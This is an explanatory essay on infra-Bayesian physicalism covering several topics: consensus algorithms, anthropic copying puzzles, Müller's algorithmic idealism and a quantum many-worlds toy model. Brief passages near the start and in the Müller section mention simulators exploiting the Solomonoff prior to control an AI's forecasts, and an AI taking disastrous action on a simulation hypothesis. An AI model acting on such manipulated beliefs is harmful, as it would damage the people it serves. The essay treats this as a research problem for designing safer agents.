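Kosoy and Appel suggest that "consensus" algorithms might protect a physicalist agent. They don't specify one, but the general idea is that the agent acts only if the action is acceptable under all its reasonably likely hypotheses, and otherwise asks a human. Suppose it considers every hypothesis with at least a millionth of the weight of the leading one. If the simulation hypothesis leads the true one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, the true hypothesis is far below that threshold and the agent ignores it. If the lead is only 32 to 1,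 the agent considers the true hypothesis and asks a human instead of taking a disastrous action. An AI with bridge rules can't solve the problem by lowering the threshold to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because it would then have to consider so many hypotheses that it would hardly ever act. Nobody has proved that the method would work for a physicalist agent.

An agent that starts with bridge rules might also discover physicalism. The 2021 post argues that AIXI couldn't do this efficiently, because a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI's is infinitely long. Kosoy later told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might get around this problem if the computer could run a short version of the agent's code. She was still somewhat confused about this, but thought an agent that began as a physicalist would have some advantages in any case.

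Kosoy also hopes to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree with each other. Aumann's agreement theorem shows that two Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. The theorem doesn't cover a conventional AI and its user, because each has a prior defined from its own point of view. Given the same evidence, the AI could become certain that it was in a simulation while the user did not. Physicalist agents don't give their own viewpoint a special status, so she conjectures that a similar theorem would rule out such disagreements. That theorem would only guarantee agreement, so the AI and its user might still both conclude that they were in a simulation if simulators lived in a universe with much simpler laws than ours.

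## What should an agent that is repeatedly copied learn to expect?

False memories can mislead an agent, and so can true ones if somebody copies it after some experiences and not after others. Imagine that 100 robots each toss a fair coin, and that a machine turns every robot that gets heads into ten. If 50 robots get heads, 500 robots remember heads afterwards and 50 remember tails. If the robots keep tossing and the machine does this after every toss, a typical robot will remember about 91% heads, and it won't be able to learn from its memory that the coin is fair.

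In IBP, an agent predicts only which histories the universe runs, but a conventional learner must also predict its own experiences. Kosoy proposed a forecast of these experiences in a forum comment, apparently in October 2020, about a year before the IBP post. In the comment, Kosoy responds to an older puzzle about copying, using infra-Bayesian learning but not the bridge transform.

### A recipe for winning the lottery

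Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, turned selective copying into a way to win the lottery. You are a computer program with a ticket whose odds are a billion to one, and you arrange to sleep through the draw. If the ticket wins, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds so that they can enjoy the news, then merges them back into one program. If the ticket loses, you simply wake up. Suppose that a trillion copies have a trillion times as much experience as one. Winning then outweighs losing by

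10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 to 1,

so you should be about 99.9% confident of waking up to good news.

The merger seems to make this permanent. Somebody who has won after five seconds has still won after fifteen, so ordinary probability gives

P(won at 15 s) = P(won at 5 s) × 1 + P(lost at 5 s) × 0,

and both probabilities are 99.9%. A few seconds of extra computing power would have steered you into a future where you are rich. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept this. When he put the problem to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. That restores the normal odds in the end, but it breaks the equation.

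A third response is to deny that you can expect to be yourself in five seconds any more than you can expect to be Britney Spears. Yudkowsky couldn't accept this either, because he doubted that a selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff by reasoning that somebody else would hit the ground.

A fourth response is to deny that identical copies add any weight, as IBP does. Yudkowsky thought this might not help, because each of the trillion copies could look at a slightly different scene and forget it before the merger. They would be different people for those ten seconds. In IBP, the result depends on the loss function. If the lottery is ordinary and the agent uses the best-off rule, the winning outcome still has a probability of one in a billion, however many winners it contains. An agent that adds up its different lives would like the scheme, because it produces an expected thousand happy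 ten-second lives. But it would value them as extra lives, and would still think its ticket was almost certain to lose.

Others tried to replace the question of what to expect with a question about what to bet. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) asks whether you would give up a chocolate bar now so that one of your trillion copies could have two if you won. If you care about the average of your copies, you refuse, because two bars for one copy barely change the average. Yudkowsky objected to such answers in the discussion below *The Anthropic Trilemma*, writing that if he jumped off a cliff and decided not to care about hitting the ground, he would still hit it. He wanted to know the rule that determines what he sees next, and that rule doesn't seem to depend on what he cares about.

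Wei Dai, who had been thinking about such cases since 1997, tried for years to find probabilities for future experiences. He gave up and concluded that a decision theory for agents that can copy and merge themselves shouldn't use them. His preferred theory, updateless decision theory, doesn't, but he saw that many human preferences depend on them. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour. Should you make as many copies as you can of yourself that will escape, so that you have less reason to expect the torture? An agent that averages over its copies would make as many as possible. Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent would need only one, because the best-off copy determines its loss. Twelve years after Yudkowsky's essay, Dai knew of no significant progress on the problem.

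### Robots that multiply

Kosoy's comment starts with a population of robots that learn from rewards by trial and error. The standard model for such a learner is a Markov decision process. The learner is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action, and the probabilities for its next state depend only on that state and action. In Kosoy's anthropic Markov decision process, one robot can have several successors, each in its own state. Formally, the model is a function

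T: A × S → Δ(ℕ^S),

which takes an action from A and a state from S and returns a probability distribution over how many robots end up in each state. Each robot remembers its whole history. The rewards are selfish, and a policy is good if a robot drawn at random from a late population can expect a high reward.

In her simplest example, the robots have no choice of action. A robot in state s0 becomes a robot in s1. A robot in s1 becomes two robots, one in s0 and one in s1. Starting from a single robot in s0, the population is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. At step 2, one robot is in s0 and the other in s1. Later robots all descend from one of these two, but not equally:

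| Step at which we ask | Robots | Share that remember s0 at step 2 | Share that remember s1 at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

An ordinary forecast gives each possible event at step 2 a single probability, so it can't give s0 a probability of 1/2 for robots at step 2 and 1/3 for robots at step 3. The two probabilities differ because the robot in s1 has had more successors by step 3, although step 2 itself hasn't changed.

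A reader objected that the problem disappears if you put each robot's memories into its state. A robot that remembers "s0, s1, s1" would then be in a different state from one that remembers "s0, s1, s0". You could calculate how many robots are in each of these larger states at every step, and a change in the shares wouldn't be a contradiction.

Kosoy replied that the robots already remember their histories. She was asking whether there is a hypothesis that a randomly chosen robot is very likely to have learned if you wait long enough, not whether an outsider could describe the population. If the apparent probabilities keep shifting, the world might always look too complicated for the robots to understand. She added that with unlimited states you can turn any environment into a Markov decision process by treating each history as a state, so the larger states alone don't make it learnable.

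In this example, however, the shares settle down. Kosoy had noticed that the ratio of the two columns approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, and she later corrected herself. If there is only one action and a finite number of states, and every state can eventually lead to every other, a consistent forecast does exist. To find it, give each state s a weight η(s) for how many distant descendants a robot in that state has, compared with robots in other states. If E(t|s) is the expected number of robots in state t that one robot in s produces, the weights satisfy

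λη(s) = Σₜ E(t|s) η(t),

where λ is the factor by which the population grows at each step in the long run. In mathematical terms, η is the leading eigenvector of the growth matrix E. The forecast for the move from s to t is E(t|s)η(t), divided by the total of these products over all the states that s can lead to.

Here the equations are λη(s0) = η(s1) and λη(s1) = η(s0) + η(s1). They give λ = 1.618, and if η(s0) is 1, η(s1) is also 1.618. A robot in s1 should therefore expect s0 with probability 1/(1 + 1.618), or 38.2%, and s1 with probability 61.8%. The shares in the table approach these values. The forecast is wrong about the last few steps before the moment you choose, but those steps are a tiny part of a long memory.

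### Expectations that depend on later choices

The correction doesn't extend to robots that can choose. Kosoy gives a second example with two states and three actions:

- Action a turns a robot in s0 into two robots in s0, and leaves a robot in s1 alone.
- Action b turns a robot in s1 into two robots in s1, and leaves a robot in s0 alone.
- Action c never makes copies. It puts the robot in s0 or s1 with equal probability.

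Suppose that 100 robots take action c, and 50 end up in s0 and 50 in s1. If they all take action a next, there are 100 robots in s0 and 50 in s1, so two-thirds of them remember that c led to s0. If they all take b instead, only one-third do. Robots that keep alternating c and a will remember c leading to s0 about two-thirds of the time, and robots that keep alternating c and b about one-third of the time, even though c is equally likely to lead to either state in both cases.

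So the right expectation for c depends on what the robots will do afterwards. A conventional hypothesis can't represent this, because it predicts the next observation only from past actions and observations. The situation resembles Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already either filled a box or left it empty, based on what it expects you to choose.

If the reward is 1 for reaching s0 and 0 for reaching s1, the average robot does best by copying itself after every success. It then remembers a reward from two-thirds of its uses of c, compared with half if it only took c. Copying after a success is a small-scale version of the first half of Yudkowsky's lottery recipe.

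### An adversary who guesses the policy

Kosoy's proposed solution is to give the robots an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, under which an agent plans for the worst distribution in a set. She describes the choice of that distribution as the work of an adversary called Murphy, who proceeds as follows:

1. Murphy picks a time n and guesses what policy the robots will follow until then.
2. He simulates the population under that policy up to time n, and draws one robot's history at random.
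3. The agent lives through the observations in that history.
4. If the agent ever acts differently from Murphy's guess, it goes to "Nirvana", where it receives the highest possible reward, 1. It also goes there after time n.

Nirvana gives Murphy a reason to guess the agent's policy correctly. Suppose the agent alternates c and a, and s0 is the rewarding state. Murphy would prefer to guess that it alternates c and b, because the history he drew would then contain fewer visits to s0. But after the first c, the next action in that history is b. The agent takes a instead, so it goes to Nirvana, and an agent that cares enough about the future gains far more from the wrong guess than it loses. Murphy also has a reason to pick a late n, since the agent gets the highest reward once time n has passed. His best plan is to guess the real policy and show the agent what a random robot would remember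 after a long time.

The hypothesis also solves the problem in the table. The share that remembers s0 at step 2 can be 1/2 if Murphy picks step 2 and 1/3 if he picks step 3. These shares come from different members of the set, so a single distribution doesn't have to produce both.

Much of this is still a proposal. Kosoy says the average robot will learn the hypothesis "assuming learnability". If it does, the late population's average reward should be almost as high as the best the hypothesis allows. She thinks this best value equals the highest average reward any policy could achieve, but says it would be interesting to verify. She also says Bayesian learners "most probably" cannot learn such environments.

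Kosoy doesn't work through the lottery, and her simple model includes no merging or memory loss. She says that describing memory loss would require something like the reader's larger states, and sketches a version in which a robot's policy depends on what it currently remembers. But you can approximate a merger by having the machine destroy all but one of the winning copies. If a billion robots each buy a ticket and one wins, after five seconds there are a trillion winners and about a billion losers, so 99.9% of the robots remember winning. After fifteen seconds there is one winner again, so one robot in a billion remembers winning.

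Bostrom's two answers are each correct about the population at a particular time, and Murphy only ever picks one time. A robot that plans for the average in the distant future gains nothing from copies that last ten seconds, but it could gain from permanent copies, as in the example with action a. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that selfish copies would have to share the prize, so a trillion times as many winners would each get a trillionth as much.

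### Counting methods as frames of reference

Kosoy has so far treated every robot as equally important. She thinks her conclusions should also hold for a weighted average, with any fixed rule for the weights, though she doesn't prove this. You then wouldn't have to decide how to count minds before learning about the world. Different ways of counting would be different "frames of reference", and you could be rational in all of them at once.

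In the second example, suppose robots alternate c and a for 100 rounds. If you draw a robot uniformly at random, it will probably remember s0 in about 67 rounds. Now suppose that each time a robot splits in two, each successor gets half the original's weight. The halving cancels the effect of the copying, so if you draw a robot according to these weights, it will probably remember s0 in about 50 rounds.

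The population contains both kinds of robot, although fewer than one in a thousand remember 50 or fewer rounds with s0. All the robots learn by the same method, but one that remembers 67 rounds with s0 will conclude that c favours s0, while one that remembers 50 will conclude that c is fair. Each is right about the robots that are typical under its own way of counting, so no robot has to hold both beliefs. The claim is that one method of learning works for the typical robots of every frame.

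In 2009, a reader of *The Anthropic Trilemma* suggested that the probabilities people experience might depend on a frame of reference, as measurements of time and speed do. Yudkowsky would probably still ask which frame he is in. In the same discussion, he argued that even if he stopped caring about copies who lost a lottery, "almost all of me" would still see a losing screen. But that claim depends on a way of counting the copies, and Kosoy thinks learning doesn't require any way of counting them to be correct.

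### A physics of what comes next

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2024) starts from the question that Yudkowsky couldn't give up. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run it in a simulation, and who asks his doctor whether he will really wake up there. The doctor laughs and says that this isn't a question, because there is a human being now and there will be a computer program later, and the patient already knows about both. Müller thinks that people may face this choice within a century or so, and that a theory is incomplete if it gives no answer to the patient's question.

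His theory has two postulates. The first is that your "self state", an abstract pattern such as the information in your brain, contains everything about you at a given moment, including what follows about your past and future. If the same pattern occurs in several places, you are the pattern and not one of its copies. The second is that the probability of your next self state is the one a universal method of induction would assign to it, given your present self state. A method is universal if it works in a wide range of possible worlds.

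Müller worked out a simple version in *Law without law* (2017). A self state is a string of zeros and ones that gains one digit at each step. Solomonoff induction gives the probability of each possible next digit, so after n ones in a row, the chance of a zero is roughly 1/n for most n. Since Solomonoff induction eventually predicts well in any computable world, the theory matches ordinary physics for an observer with enough data.

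Conversely, if a program K bits long can specify a computable process, the probability that your experiences will settle into the pattern of that process is at least 2⁻ᴷ. Müller uses this to explain why we seem to live in a world with simple laws, without assuming that there is a world. The program has to specify your place in the world as well as its laws, much like the bridge rules that IBP tries to avoid.

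The number of copies doesn't affect the prediction. Even if the universe contains 10¹⁰⁰ Boltzmann brains in exactly your state, induction extends the regular pattern in your memories, so you should expect an ordinary day on Earth. By the same reasoning, copies that your computer makes after the lottery draw shouldn't change what you expect before it. But Müller's simple version can't handle the merger, because its strings never lose a digit. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of his essay, Müller calls this the erasure problem and says he is still working on it.

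In both Müller's theory and IBP, there is no fact about which of several identical copies you are, but the two differ on what you will experience next. Müller imagines that you are watching Charlie, who lives in a simulation on your desk, and you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. In IBP, the universe now runs Charlie's program on the sight of the rabbit, so she experiences a history in which she sees it. According to Müller, the probabilities of what she experiences next depend only on her state before you interfered. She will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, and the astonished Charlie on your screen is a very unlikely continuation of her.

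Müller's theory seems to give the probabilities that a conventional agent needed at the door to the red and green rooms, for which Kosoy and Appel did not provide a theory of which copy one will experience. If one room took three fewer bits to describe, given what the agent already knew, it would be about eight times as likely. But the number of bits depends on which universal computer you use, and Müller counts something as a prediction only if it is the same for all of them. A difference of three bits is too small to meet that requirement. His theory therefore probably can't predict which colour the agent will see, though it does imply that the agent shouldn't expect the life of a Boltzmann brain.

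Simulators might try to exploit the Solomonoff prior to control an AI's forecasts. In Müller's theory, the prior determines what an observer sees, so a forecast the simulators controlled would come true for the AI that made it.

### Counting robots and counting histories

Kosoy counted robots in her 2020 comment, but in 2022 she told Filan that the number of identical copies isn't well defined. The two positions are harder to reconcile than they may look, because the duplicates that action a produces are exact copies, with the same memories and in the same state. Under the bridge transform of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, they are two runs of the same program on the same history.

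They can still make a difference in IBP if they separate later. Suppose that a single robot takes action c, then a, then c again, and that chance acts independently on each copy. Compare two histories that both end in s0:

| State after the first c | State after the second c | Expected number of robots | Probability that the history occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | s0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| s1 | s0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

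The expected number of robots with the first history is twice the expected number with the other. IBP uses the probability that a history occurs at all, which is only 1.5 times as high for the first history, because both duplicates may reach s0 and then share a history again. If action a made a thousand copies instead of two, the ratio of expected numbers would be 1,000 to 1, but the ratio of probabilities could never exceed 2 to 1.

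The rewards also differ. The original IBP rules out averages. The non-monotonic version allows them, but it still can't give a history more weight just because more robots share it.

The two theories also have different purposes. The comment describes what a conventional learner would come to believe in a world that copies it, and the answer depends on which robots you call typical. A physicalist robot that knew how the copying machine worked would know that the coin was fair even if it remembered 91% heads, and it would choose its policy by considering every history that the universe might run.

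## Are the branches of a quantum measurement copies of the agent?

The robots misjudged a fair coin because a machine copied some of them more often than others. On one reading of quantum mechanics, ordinary measurements also copy people. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* explains that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in the many-worlds interpretation, which began with Hugh Everett in 1957. Suppose you measure an electron, and a lamp lights up red or green to show the result. You see red in one branch and green in another. In IBP's terms, these two versions of you look like diverged copies.

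Counting the branches gives the wrong odds. Quantum theory assigns each outcome an amplitude, and by the Born rule, the outcome's probability is the square of the amplitude's size. A physicist can prepare the electron so that red has a probability of 90%, even though there are only two results. Sebens and Carroll (2014) argue in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* that you shouldn't treat the branches as equally probable even after they have split but before you have registered the result. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* finds a tension between ignoring identical copies, as IBP does, and some of the most appealing derivations of the Born rule. IBP avoids the tension by assuming a form of the rule, so it doesn't explain where the rule comes from.

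### A value for every observable

An observable is a quantity that can be measured. Some observables, such as a particle's position and momentum, can't be measured together, and quantum theory gives no joint probabilities for them. Kosoy described to Filan a hypothesis in which every observable nevertheless has a value. The Born rule fixes the probabilities for each observable separately, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the values are correlated.

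*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* turns this idea into a toy model. Kosoy contributed several of the core ideas, and Gergely, the post's author, worked out the details. The agent consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, it observes its environment, takes the action its policy prescribes, and records the observation and the action on the tape. The agent and environment evolve together as one quantum system that never collapses to a single result. The programs in Γ are only the agent's responses to possible observations, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about them.

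Once you choose a policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities for every observable of the joint system at every time, including many that nobody could measure in practice. The bridge transform then shows which of the agent's responses the observables' values encode. Gergely applies the transform to finite collections of observables and keeps only the beliefs allowed for every collection.

The useful number is the highest probability that no copy of the agent has a given history. The highest probability that some copy has it is always 1, because the agent can never rule out that a program is running.

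### Why one copy might be enough

Suppose that red and green are equally likely, and that the agent's policy is to raise its left hand in either case. To find out whether a red copy exists, compare this with a policy that differs only on red:

| Tape | Left on red, left on green | Right on red, left on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red, left | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red, right | 0 | 1/2 |
| Green, left | 1/2 | 1/2 |

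If the tape shows "green, left", it contains no information about what the agent would have done on red. So if the tape were the only observable, the probability that there is no red copy could be as high as 1/2, and so could the probability that there is no green copy. The agent could believe that exactly one copy exists and that it is equally likely to be the red or the green one.

The Knightian uncertainty matters once there are more observables, such as the same tape read an hour later. If the two readings were independent, the probability that neither showed red would be only 1/4, as with the two unreliable servers. With thousands of independent observables, both copies would almost certainly exist. But the agent doesn't know how the readings are correlated, so it also considers the case where they always match, and the limit stays at 1/2.

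Under the monotonicity principle, the agent's worst case is the set of correlations with which the fewest programs run. Kosoy told Filan that it is "as if the universe is really lazy". She expected an ordinary measurement to leave one copy of the agent with one result, and several copies to appear only if the agent itself were put in a superposition, like Schrödinger's cat, which is in a superposition of alive and dead.

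### Where the second copy comes from

Gergely found that the strict version of this claim is false. The joint system also has observables that compare the two branches. If the agent always raises its left hand, the final quantum state combines "red, left" and "green, left" in equal parts. One observable tests whether the whole system is in exactly this state.

| Policy | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
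| Left on both | 1 |
| Right on red, left on green | 1/4 |
| Left on red, right on green | 1/4 |
| Right on both | 0 |

Under the first policy, the answer is certain to be "yes". Changing the response to either colour makes "yes" much less likely, so the answer carries information about both responses. The tampering argument behind the bridge transform then gives a probability of at most 1/4 that there is no red copy, and the same bound for the green copy. Both copies therefore exist with probability at least 1/2.

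Using every observable lowers the limit for each copy to about 0.13, so both exist with a probability of at least 0.73. Nobody has to carry out these measurements, because every observable has a value in this hypothesis. The second copy therefore appears without anyone experimenting on the agent, which differs from what Kosoy told Filan.

The example is the smallest possible, with two observations, two actions and a single step. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that the one-copy claim might hold in the limit of many actions. Another observable in the paper makes this plausible. With two actions, it gives an upper bound of 1/3 on the probability of a missing red copy. Extending the calculation to k actions gives (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 0.47 for ten actions and approaches the tape's upper bound of 1/2 as k grows. This doesn't prove the claim, because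 some other observable might give a smaller upper bound.

### How closely the copies follow the Born rule

The post's main theorem concerns any set of histories with a total Born probability of p. The highest probability that no copy has any of these histories is between

1 − √(p(2 − p)) and 1 − p.

The upper bound comes from reading the tape, which shows one of the histories with probability p. Adding observables can only lower the limit.

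The lower bound comes from comparing the agent's policy with a second policy that differs only on these histories. The two policies lead to the same quantum state in the other branches, but the tape holds different records in these branches. The inner product of the two states is 1 − p, so the outcome distributions of any measurement on them differ by a total variation distance of at most √(1 − (1 − p)²) = √(p(2 − p)). Because the correlations are unrestricted, a single belief can reach this bound for all observables at once.

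| Born probability of the result | Highest probability that no copy sees it |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.986 to 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 to 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 to 0.01 |

The bounds are loose for an even chance but tight for very likely or very unlikely results, which is enough to recover the statistics that physicists observe. Suppose the agent measures 100 electrons, each with a 90% chance of red. If you count the 2¹⁰⁰ possible records equally, more than 99.99% have 70 reds or fewer. The Born probability of getting 70 reds or fewer is less than one in ten million. By the theorem, the probability that no copy has such a record can be more than 99.95%.

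In a later review below the post, Kosoy accepts that several branches can coexist, but says that only some of them exist, according to a well-defined probability distribution. She adds that any statistical test will confirm the Born rule in the long run for every copy, as long as contact with the surroundings keeps the branches from interfering with each other.

Copies can also disappear. In the model, the probability that some copy has the beginning of a history can be higher than the probability that some copy has any completed version of it. A copy could therefore see red at the first step and have no continuation in any branch. Gergely says that this needs further discussion. It could matter to a selfish agent, since the physicalised loss assigns the worst possible value to the unlived part of a life.

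### What should a selfish agent do?

Suppose a red result gives the agent a loss of 0 and a green result a loss of 1, and the two results have equal Born probabilities. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, in which the measurement collapses the system to one result, the expected loss is 0.5. In the toy model, the best-off copy determines the loss, so the agent loses 1 only if no red copy exists, and its expected loss is about 0.13. If this carried over to a choice, the agent would prefer the measurement to a certain loss of 0.2, whereas someone who expected a single result would take the certain loss.

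In IBP, a branch in which the agent survives may not exist. IBP therefore doesn't imply quantum immortality, the idea that you should expect to survive any quantum danger because you survive in some branch. For example, suppose that the agent avoids a loss of 1 only if 20 such electrons in a row all show red. The Born probability of this is about one in a million, so by the theorem, the agent's expected loss is above 0.998.

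The two theories nearly agree about an agent that can recover from bad luck. If each observation fully determines the state of the environment, and some policy can always take the agent from any observed state to any other, the lowest average loss per step becomes the same in both theories in the long run. Any policy that is close to the best in one theory is also close to the best in the other. If the first outcome is irreversible, the expected losses can still differ, because IBP gives more weight to the branches with lower losses.

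### Wigner's friend

The choice can change completely if somebody measures the agent itself. *On the significance of Wigner’s Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), by Caroline Jones and Markus Müller, describes a thought experiment that Eugene Wigner introduced in 1961. A friend measures a particle and sees one of two possible results. Wigner, who can measure the friend and the particle together, describes them as a single quantum system in which both results are still present.

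In Gergely's version, the friend also acts on what she sees. Say that she sees red or green with equal probability and then presses a left or right button. Wigner's measurement of the laboratory shows which button she pressed and whether the red and green branches combine with the same sign ("plus") or opposite signs ("minus"). If she presses left in both branches, Wigner is certain to get "left, plus". But if she thinks her own observation collapsed the laboratory's quantum state, she expects "left, plus" and "left, minus" with equal probability.

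Suppose the friend's loss depends only on Wigner's result. For illustration, let the loss be 0 for "left, plus", 1 for "left, minus" and 0.1 for either result with "right".

| Friend's policy | Expected loss if her observation causes a collapse | Expected loss without a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left on red, right on green | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A friend who believes in collapse presses right. A friend who follows IBP presses left, as would someone who expects no collapse. Wigner's result depends on what her program does on red and on green, so she has to choose a policy for both copies.

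The friend has to choose a button before Wigner measures anything, and the table shows that the best choice depends on when the collapse happens. This counts against a reader's objection that the Copenhagen interpretation works perfectly well as a tool for prediction. The reader argued that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, and that their measurements never conflict.

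### Locality and relativity

Filan asked how this account fits with Bell's theorem, which shows that no theory can reproduce quantum predictions if each experiment has a single result and nothing influences anything faster than light. Kosoy replied that her account was "absolutely not local" but, as far as she could tell, compatible with special relativity. She contrasted it with the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which gives particles definite paths but needs a preferred frame of reference. The toy model doesn't include relativity, and the post says only that the approach should extend to it.

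She has since become less certain about locality. In a reply below the post, she points out that Bell's theorem assumes ordinary probability distributions and a single world, whereas IBP uses sets of contributions and allows several copies. The account might therefore be local in some sense, but she has no strong reason to believe it is.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model starts by separating the agent from the world, a boundary physicalism is supposed to remove. It also specifies directly how the policy affects physics. In a realistic hypothesis, this connection would come from an account of how the agent came to exist, which nobody has formalised.

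Another reader asked whether one could add infra-Bayesian decision-making to any precise interpretation of quantum mechanics. Gergely replied that one would first have to choose which worlds exist and how to describe them, and that the expected loss would depend on these choices. IBP avoids this because its loss is defined only in terms of computations.

The result also depends on the monotonicity principle. The result shows how an agent that plans for the fewest copies should act, but does not settle whether the other branches exist. If all the branches existed whatever the agent did, the universe would not affect a selfish agent's choice, and the same is true of any universe in which every history occurs.

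Kosoy calls the quantum work a milestone, but says somebody still needs to recheck it for the theory in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which drops the monotonicity principle.
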